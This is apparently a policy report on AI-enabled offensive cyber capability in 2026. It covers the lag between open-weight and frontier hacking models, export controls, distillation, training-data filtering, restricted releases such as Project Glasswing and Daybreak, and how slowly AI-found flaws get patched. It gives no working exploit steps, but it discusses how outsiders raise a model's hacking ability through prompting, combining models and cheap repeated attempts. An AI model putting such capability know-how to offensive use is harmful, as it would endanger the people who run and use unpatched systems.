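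The largest remaining question is how well AI models perform against live defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need such defenders because simpler settings have become too easy for the models. It adds that these tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. A single success rate will therefore be hard to interpret, because it will reflect both the model's ability and the security team's.

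### A threshold or fast growth

The earlier arithmetic on chains of steps shows that the number of completed attacks can jump without a jump in the models' underlying skill. But the task-length results suggest that this skill did improve faster in the spring of 2026. The improvement wasn't limited to one company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of Anthropic's claims pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. The best interpretation is that general skill is growing fast and crosses a separate threshold for each kind of target.

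Even if each network becomes vulnerable suddenly, total harm to society can rise fairly smoothly, because some networks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks on a country's company networks would take a human expert anywhere from 5 to 320 hours, with a sixth of the networks in each doubling of that time (5 to 10 hours, 10 to 20 hours, and so on). If the length of attack that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, another sixth of the networks become vulnerable every 4.7 months, and all of them are vulnerable after about 28 months.

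In this example, a control that keeps outsiders six months behind protects about a fifth of the networks at any moment while the rise continues. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would protect half. Faster progress therefore makes each month of lag more valuable, as long as defenders can use the time, but it also gives them more to do each month.

Flaws in shared software fit this picture less well. Millions of people use the same browser, so the first model that can write a full exploit for it may expose them all at once. Harm could rise suddenly, at least until the maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix.

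Attacks outside the laboratory have so far looked more like the gradual case. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited weren't new, and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. This is weak evidence about the newest models, because developers restrict those models' full hacking abilities and the attackers may have used older models.

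Defenders can't count on accurate warning of the next threshold. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress was still faster than predicted. AISI expected defenders to have until at least 2027 before a model could solve Zero Energy, but one that could was already on sale in September. Toner's adaptation buffer may therefore be shorter than planners expect.

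## How far outsiders are behind, and what shortens the lag

In mid-2026, the best open-weight model was about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is much shorter than the year or two that Toner says many nonproliferation advocates have in mind. By November, the gap had almost disappeared on some tests but was still wide on others.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

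A lag shrinks because reaching any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to cheaper computing and better algorithms. The computing power that a dollar buys for AI doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for a standard image-recognition result every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends would halve the cost about every six and a half months. The prices they quote for ImageNet, a standard test, fit that rate. Training a model to classify 93% of its pictures correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

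If everyone uses the same methods and spending stays constant, a developer with half the leader's budget reaches each capability level six and a half months after the leader. The delay is 13 months with a quarter of the budget and about 22 months with a tenth. Smaller developers eventually reach each level through the access effect, while the performance effect keeps the leader ahead in the meantime.

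Real developers depart from both assumptions. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors have doubled their spending on training about every two years, and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The leaders also share less. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Both changes lengthen the lag. The lag shortens when performance nears a ceiling, because the leaders have almost nothing left to gain and others can catch up. This happened with software for reading handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s.

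In a RAND report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) looks at the same fall in cost from the outsiders' side. In his model, each actor compares what a capability is worth with what it costs to get. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability, but the authorities are still willing to let only some of them have it. Enforcement therefore gets harder every year even if the rules stay the same, and may eventually cost more than governments can sustain. Sytsma doesn't treat that outcome as inevitable, because it requires several conditions to hold at once and policy can influence most of them.

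Export controls and rules on cloud computing delay outsiders for a limited time by raising their costs. The halving time above gives a rough estimate of the delay. A control that doubles the cost delays an outsider by six and a half months, because the cost halves in that time. A delay of 13 months requires quadrupling the cost, and a delay of 26 months requires multiplying it by sixteen.

The number of actors to monitor grows as the price of a capability falls. Suppose ten organisations would pay $100 million for it, and each tenfold fall in price multiplies that number by ten. After about three and a half years, the price is $1 million and a thousand organisations would pay for it. If inspectors spend the same amount on each one, they need a hundred times their original budget. Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. He also wants governments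 to use the time to guard the other things an attacker needs to cause harm with an AI capability, since these may stay scarce after the models are widely available.

### Lags measured in months

Testers usually measure the lag by finding a closed model that scored about the same as a new open-weight one and counting the months between the two releases. AISI did this with 70 short hacking tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at every level of difficulty. On the simulated network attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

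CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 more broadly, using nine tests of hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself claimed a lag of three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

| Open-weight model | Source and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
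| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall capability | about 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI, nine tests in five fields | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek's own estimate | 3 to 6 months |

AISI's headline lag of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking at the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, also gives a less favourable interpretation of AISI's short-task results, placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would put it five to eight months behind.

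AISI says the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two ranges overlap and each covers only a few models, so the narrowing is plausible but not certain. Epoch AI's averages are shorter and suggest the gap has widened slightly, with about three months for 2023 to October 2025 and four months since January 2026. In 2024, its estimates ranged from 5 to 22 months.

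Comparing release dates makes the lag look shorter than it is, because developers have a model for some time before they release it. It also leaves out capabilities that outsiders have not yet matched. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If they took a year, the lag for that level of skill would be 12 months, and nobody could measure it before April 2027. However, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance, and this makes the lag look longer.

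### Why the measurements disagree

Developers' own numbers tend to be the most flattering. The company behind GLM-5.2 placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 had come out only the month before. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But on CAISI's own software engineering test, which no model could have seen in training, it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 followed the same pattern a month later. It came close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but fell far behind on independent tests of hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

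Familiar test questions can't be the whole explanation, though. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security tested seven models on web applications it had built for the test, each with 14 planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. No closed model in the test did better, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 39 times as much as DeepSeek for each confirmed flaw. The test included no Anthropic models.

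The company Vals found a similarly small gap when it tested models on whole networks. Wired reported the tests the same month, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises them. Vals built two simulated company networks. In the easier scenario, a model had to get in through a public website. In the harder one, it had to break into one company and use that access to reach another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which is available only to approved users, completed about 81% of the objectives overall, and DeepSeek's open-weight model completed 73%.

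Most of that difference came from the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's reached 21. If the overall figures give the two scenarios equal weight, DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead in the easier one, by about 78% to 75%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

These results don't show that outsiders have caught up with the best restricted hacking models. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the more restricted tier, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test. Vals may therefore not have tested the strongest model available to approved users. Converting an eight-point difference into months of lag would also require running older closed models on the same networks.

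A harder test showed a clear gap between closed and open-weight models. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* reports that the company gave five models a working exploit for a recently repaired flaw in widely used web software and asked them to adapt it to a new target. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. Of the three open-weight models, GLM-5.3 got part of the way but had not finished after more than 20 hours, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't complete the first step. All three are newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been out since at least July. The test covered only one flaw, and Hacktron sells security services.

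The performance ceiling described by Pilz and colleagues explains much of this pattern. Followers catch up on tasks easy enough for the leaders to score near the top, but the gap stays open on tasks that only the leaders can do. A single lag for "hacking" therefore averages over tasks that outsiders can already do and tasks they may not manage for a long time. The lag that matters for misuse is the one for the particular task that would cause harm.

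### How much of the lag controls add

All these figures measure the total lag. Nobody can observe the added lag directly, because that would require knowing how far behind outsiders would be without the control.

Withholding weights has the simplest counterfactual. If the leading developers published each model's weights on release, the lag would be zero, so in one sense withholding accounts for all of it. But most companies would keep their weights private to protect their business even if nobody worried about misuse. A legal duty to withhold would add no lag for those companies, but it would add a lot for a leading developer that wanted to publish, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023.

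Chip controls lengthen the lag by making it harder for outsiders to train an equivalent model. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (Transformer) reports that Liang, DeepSeek's chief, expects China to need years to catch up. It adds that OpenAI planned to use about eight times DeepSeek's total effective computing power on an automated research "intern" in 2026. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier.

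A disadvantage that large should produce a longer lag than anyone has measured. By the cost arithmetic above, a developer with an eighth of the computing power should be almost 20 months behind, but CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure isn't a budget for training one model and costs may fall faster for language models than they did for image recognition. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers get more from each chip or get help from elsewhere. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's design delivers 2.5 times as much "intelligence" per unit of computing. If that means the same result with 40% of the computing, it is equivalent to almost nine months of ordinary progress.

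Chip smuggling may also help outsiders catch up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore among the alleged grey markets, and considers it outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* raises another objection, that overly strict controls encourage others to develop competing technology that may end up better. Transformer accepts that export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking but replies that timing matters most, because the controls will have worked if China needs years to catch up in chipmaking and the most dangerous period comes sooner.

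The gap that AISI measured narrowed while the United States was restricting chip exports. That is weak evidence against the controls, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them. American policy has also been inconsistent. In June 2026 the government applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. According to Lawfare, the developer withdrew the models for everyone because it couldn't tell its users' nationalities in real time. The next day, GLM-5.2 appeared as a free download. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, who worked on export restrictions in the Biden administration, complained that Washington was banning Claude Fable while selling China the chips to build its own version.

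Distillation shortens the lag by letting outsiders copy a model's capabilities, and controlling it would restore the lag that copying removes. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that distillation helps China's AI industry remain "an even faster follower". The Atlantic Council notes that the White House treated it as a national security concern in an April 2026 memorandum. Anthropic has reportedly acted against distillers who worked through subsidiaries in Singapore. The Atlantic Council compares the problem to spyware, whose sellers move when one country tightens its rules.

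Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. Anthropic says it has cut the amount of data distillers collect by at least 90%, which offers a way to find out. If distillation is the main reason for the short lag, models trained after that cut should fall further behind the frontier, at least on skills that are hard to learn from other data. The tests by Vals and A Security show no general sign of a growing lag so far, although DeepSeek may have gathered its data before the defences improved.

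### What changes the lag abruptly

Falling costs shorten the lag gradually, but a theft could eliminate it immediately. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The thief of a frontier model gets all of its capabilities, perhaps before customers do. If the thief keeps the model private, other outsiders remain as far behind as before. The thief also starts to fall behind again when the next frontier model arrives, unless it can steal that one too. A single theft is therefore most damaging just after a model has crossed a sharp threshold, because an attacker who has the capability doesn't need a newer model.

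Outsiders can also get more out of a model they already have. Slashdot's *China's AI Matches Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Causing Worry Over US Restrictions* reports researchers' claims that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs when given further instructions. If so, anyone who had already downloaded GLM-5.2 could make the same improvement without waiting for a new model. Axios reports a similar claim by the security company Aisle that its own system outperforms Mythos in several tests, but does not independently confirm it.

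Combining models can also shorten the lag. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and the open-weight GLM-5.1 through ten scenarios. DeepSeek was weaker on its own, but it approached the problems differently, so the two together could do more than either alone. Testing a single model at release can miss such gains, and if someone discovers them later, the developer can't recall the weights.

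Low prices make these methods easier to use. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with the stronger model, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with the weaker one. The extra attempts help only with tasks that the weaker model can sometimes do.

Faster AI-assisted research could lengthen the lag instead. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, the companies with the most computing power can run the most automated researchers. Transformer suggests that a short-term lead might then become permanent. Pilz and colleagues raise the same possibility and add that frontier developers increasingly keep their new methods secret, so discoveries spread mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs, or rivals who find the same thing independently. A method that does spread could suddenly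 help outsiders, because it would let them train a better model on the chips they already have.

Even if frontier developers always stay ahead, outsiders could eventually reach any given capability, and faster progress at the frontier would give them more dangerous capabilities to reach.

### A developer that removes its own data

An open-weight developer can also choose to lengthen the lag. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026, it said it had removed material related to hacking from the model's training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found such material in the text used in the middle of training and in the practice tasks used for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Moonshot kept the model's general programming skills.

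Moonshot's filtered Kimi model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody has independently verified these results and that the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. That predecessor, Kimi K3, had come out less than four months earlier. If Moonshot's models improved steadily over that time, filtering set the new model back by less than four months on the company's own test.

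Whether the setback lasts depends on how easily others can train the missing skills back in. The best evidence that they may struggle is a 2025 biology study by the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and AISI, described in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*. The researchers removed 8 to 9% of the training data to keep dangerous biology out of their models, which still did as well as unfiltered ones on standard tests. The filtering held up against later training on up to 25,000 papers about subjects such as virology, which made it over ten times as effective as earlier methods.

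Hacking ability is probably harder to remove. A model can program well without knowing virology, but finding flaws in programs draws on the same knowledge as writing programs. Moonshot's filtered model kept most of its score, which fits this explanation.

Filtering by one company also does little if another publishes a model with the same capabilities. Moonshot says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but it could keep that commitment and still match the best closed models on the day they come out. China has proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover open-weight models, they could add more lag than any one company's choice, at least for people outside China.

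### The same months can hide a wider gap

A lag in months is a poor measure of how much weaker outsiders' models are. The table shows how many times longer the hacking tasks are that frontier models can complete, compared with those that outsiders' models can. It uses AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for task length, which were 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The last row uses a hypothetical, faster pace.

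| Doubling time | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times | 64 times |

Taking the middle of each of AISI's ranges, the lag fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 in 2026. At the doubling times AISI estimated, frontier models could complete tasks 2 times as long as outsiders' models could in 2025, and 2.25 times as long in 2026. This calculation assumes that both groups move along the same path at the same pace, which the jump in April 2026 makes doubtful, but it shows why a shorter lag needn't mean a smaller difference in ability.

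Newer models can also have abilities that older ones lack. On AISI's hardened network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved, the newer models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. An outsider one generation behind would have been unable to complete that attack, despite being only a few months behind.

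When harm rises smoothly with capability, a wider capability gap means that the same time lag delays more harm. But a wider gap doesn't lengthen the delay if the harm comes at a sharp threshold. Outsiders who are six months behind cross that threshold six months after the leaders do, however far ahead the leaders have moved by then.

### A year or two

Most of the measured lags would have to at least double to reach a year. By the earlier cost calculation, lengthening a 5.5-month lag to 12 months would require doubling outsiders' costs, and lengthening it to 24 months would require raising them about sevenfold. The increase would have to apply to every route, because outsiders can take whichever is quickest.

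Outsiders who can use only their own computers wait longer than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, it would take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer. These people have to wait until a much smaller model is as good. But anyone with a little money can rent a server, so the extra delay mainly protects against attackers who are poor or afraid of leaving records with a cloud company.

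None of these measurements covers help with pathogens. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its hacking results about other capabilities, and CAISI's nine tests include natural sciences but not the work a biological attack would require. The lag in biology could be longer, because filtering seems to work better there and developers of open-weight models could adopt it. It could be shorter if those models already contain enough of the necessary knowledge and their users lack only the skill to apply it. A government that plans for a year or two of warning in biology is relying on a number that the tests don't support even for hacking, where the evidence is best.

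## Restricted release of hacking-capable models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell openly. It gave the model to selected defenders instead, and over the following months OpenAI did much the same with its own hacking models. Both companies wanted defenders to fix important software before attackers had equally good tools. These releases are the closest thing so far to a real test of deliberate delay, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the restrictions.

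### Who got access and on what terms

Anthropic called its programme Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and says more than 40 organisations would get the model. They were to find and fix flaws in their own software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Partners initially had to keep their findings confidential, but Anthropic dropped that condition in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

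In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access to the model.

In October, the company merged Glasswing with a second programme for vetted security workers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes the new version's three tiers. The lowest is for defensive work such as responding to break-ins, and individual researchers and maintainers of open-source software can apply. The middle tier adds authorised test attacks and admits only organisations. The highest has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such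 as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government vet this group jointly.

OpenAI admitted more people than Anthropic from the start. It began verifying the identities of individual security workers in February, and in April it offered its highest tier of verified users a model tuned for hacking tasks. Neowin noted that by the time of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's programme covered thousands of developers, while Anthropic's covered a few selected companies. OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, started in May, according to The Hacker News (2026).

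Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically to find and exploit flaws. Customers must prove their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the models. OpenAI said the purpose was to reach trusted defenders before attackers use AI "at scale".

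When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it applied the same principle within a single model. The public version can do defensive tasks, but OpenAI restricts the strongest hacking abilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, first to selected Daybreak Red customers, including security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that requests must come from approved networks by default, and that OpenAI limits requests that could severely harm essential services.

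### How far ahead Mythos was

Withholding a model delays outsiders' access only to abilities they can't get elsewhere. The security writer Bruce Schneier doubted that Mythos had any such abilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project a fantastic publicity move and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of exploit writing, into an index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people who thought the two models were equally capable had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or for tests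 on which both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were spending far more on searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited file-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools he had used before. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were dangerous.

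Others were less certain than Schneier. Rob Wiblin, who had warned in April of an "actual disaster" if criminals got the model, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he objected to the benchmarks his critics relied on. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, thought the model showed a dangerous threshold effect.

If Epoch AI is right, the restriction did little to stop outsiders from finding flaws but much more to stop them from turning flaws into working attacks. Attackers need a working exploit. Defenders also benefit from having one, because it proves that a flaw is real, but they can repair many flaws without it.

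### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Within weeks, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By the end of July, they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all grades. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and CNA reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The figure doesn't show how many flaws the partners repaired.

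Companies that found flaws in their own code could start repairing them immediately. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Public agencies reported smaller successes with OpenAI's models. The Polish agency CERT Polska found six flaws in widely used router software. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the agency had observed.

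Open-source software, which anyone can use and which often depends on volunteer maintainers, has done much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and by May 22 Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in them as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though some were less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

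Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 flaws are still open, so it is weak evidence of how long those will take.

The security company VulnCheck has tracked Anthropic's public record of these scans. The table combines Anthropic's figures from May with two later counts, one from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and one from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

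| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 75 (serious flaws only) |
| September 8 | 26,153 | 202 |
| November 9 | 37,966 | 217 |

In November, 0.6% of the findings had a recorded fix, but most of the rest had never reached a maintainer. People have to check each finding before Anthropic reports it, unless maintainers ask for unchecked findings. By October 8, they had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, puts the number reported to maintainers at 4,866. About 4% of those have a recorded fix.

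Between September and November, the record gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. At that rate of fixes, maintainers would need more than 50 years to clear the reports they already have. The true rate is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it and because Anthropic did not update the record from May until September. But even with five times as many fixes, most reported flaws would still be open.

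Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product, helps businesses scan and repair their own code. Its users patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. That is almost ten times the number of patches recorded in open-source software over seven months of scanning with a stronger, restricted model. The flaws may have been easier, and the figure comes from Anthropic itself, but the gap suggests that having staff who can change the code matters more than how good the model is at finding flaws.

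Later projects try to give maintainers fixes along with reports of flaws. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Press accounts disagree about whether the flaws were patched. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays one report that the software's owners had patched everything and another that OpenAI had only prepared the patches. The difference matters because a patch protects users only after maintainers accept it and users install it.

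### Time and deadlines

More time doesn't always lead to more patches. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a software company that knows about a flaw and a public body that decides when to publish it. The company pays for the repair but bears only part of the damage from attacks, so it usually takes longer to fix the flaw than is best for society. The public body can speed up the repair by shortening the period of secrecy.

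Data on real flaws support this. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publishing a flaw raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Companies also responded faster to more severe flaws, and open-source developers patched faster than closed-source ones.

On this evidence, a lag with no end date is a weak incentive to fix flaws, and a known deadline is a better one. Anthropic already follows the industry's convention of publishing flaws after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The 530 serious flaws it had reported by May 22 would have reached a 90-day limit by August 20. On September 8, its record showed only 202 fixes for flaws of any severity. Even if all 202 were for flaws in that group, more than 60% of the 530 still had no recorded fix after the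 deadline. Anthropic had reported some of the 530 without checking them first, and the usual deadline may not have applied to those.

A deadline works on a company that could fix a flaw sooner but would rather spend the money elsewhere. It can't do much to speed up volunteers who already have more reports than they can read. Open-source developers fixed flaws faster in the 2010 study, but no AI model was sending them thousands of reports then. Anthropic seems to accept that deadlines have this limit. Its new scanner sends unchecked findings directly to projects that opt in, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) notes that these findings carry no mandatory 90-day deadline.

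The scanner also moves the work of checking from Anthropic to maintainers. In an early trial, professional testers reviewed 97 of its serious findings. They judged 85 good enough for formal disclosure and one invalid; the rest duplicated known problems. An engineer at OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those people write, and sometimes better. But Curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. A project with staff can handle a few bad reports more easily than one without.

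The date when outsiders would get an equivalent model was also a deadline, but nobody knew when it would be. In June, Anthropic told the industry to expect many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which meant December at the earliest.

### When an open-weight model caught up

An open-weight model may have matched Mythos Preview sooner. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judges that GLM-5.3 has reached its level. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, implies that the developer of GLM-5.3 released it by mid-September, a little over five months after Glasswing began.

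That would be a surprisingly short lag. Open-weight models were usually four to seven months behind, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in writing exploits, so outsiders continuing along the old trend would have needed roughly a year to catch up. They may have made a similar jump, helped by the copying that Anthropic accuses GLM-5.3's developer of. Or GLM-5.3 may match Mythos Preview at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. Hacktron's test supports the second explanation, since GLM-5.3 had not finished adapting an exploit after 20 hours, but the test compared it with newer closed models.

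If the lag was five months, Mozilla fixed the 271 Firefox flaws in time, since it needed only weeks. But the great majority of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers had been exposed for about two months by November, and were still exposed. Landolt and colleagues had calculated that the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which is very close to what defenders got if the lag was five months. However, they assumed that defenders need about nine weeks to deal with a flaw, and many open-source projects took far longer.

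An unpatched flaw is dangerous only if an attacker can find it too. Anthropic has not published the details of most of these flaws, so an outsider with GLM-5.3 would have to search the same code and recognise the same mistakes. Some attackers can surely do this. In experiments with GLM-5.3, Epoch AI found a flaw in Firefox and built a website that could copy files from a visitor's computer. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

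### Black October

In the second half of October, so many critical flaws became public within a few days that people began calling the month "Black October". The most serious were two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of websites whose language can be identified. Two security groups had found them with AI. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, Calif used OpenAI's frontier models as part of an OpenAI project called Patch the Planet, and Google's Wiz used in-house models. People had raised the possibility of such an attack as early as 2004, but nobody had managed to make one work.

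The maintainers gave website owners 18 hours' notice of the patch so they could prepare to install it. The notice also told attackers where to look. Details leaked within hours, after somebody accidentally released a video of the flaw in use. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* concludes that fixing a flaw now "sets a timer for its exploitation", because attackers can use AI to work backwards from any clue. The official patch came out on October 21 but didn't cover older versions of PHP, so volunteers had to help supply updates for those.

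Governments told website owners to install the patch at once or go offline, and several government websites in Europe shut down for a time. The internet company Cloudflare saw attempted attacks rise from thousands before the leak to millions afterward, though many of these attempts may have hit sites that were already safe.

Other security flaws were disclosed in the same days. GitLab, a platform for software developers, fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score that affected 12 years of releases. An Indian company turned out to have issued security keys of three digits or fewer, when 116 digits are normal. Microsoft released its largest update ever, covering more than 1,400 flaws, many of which Claude had apparently helped find, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*.

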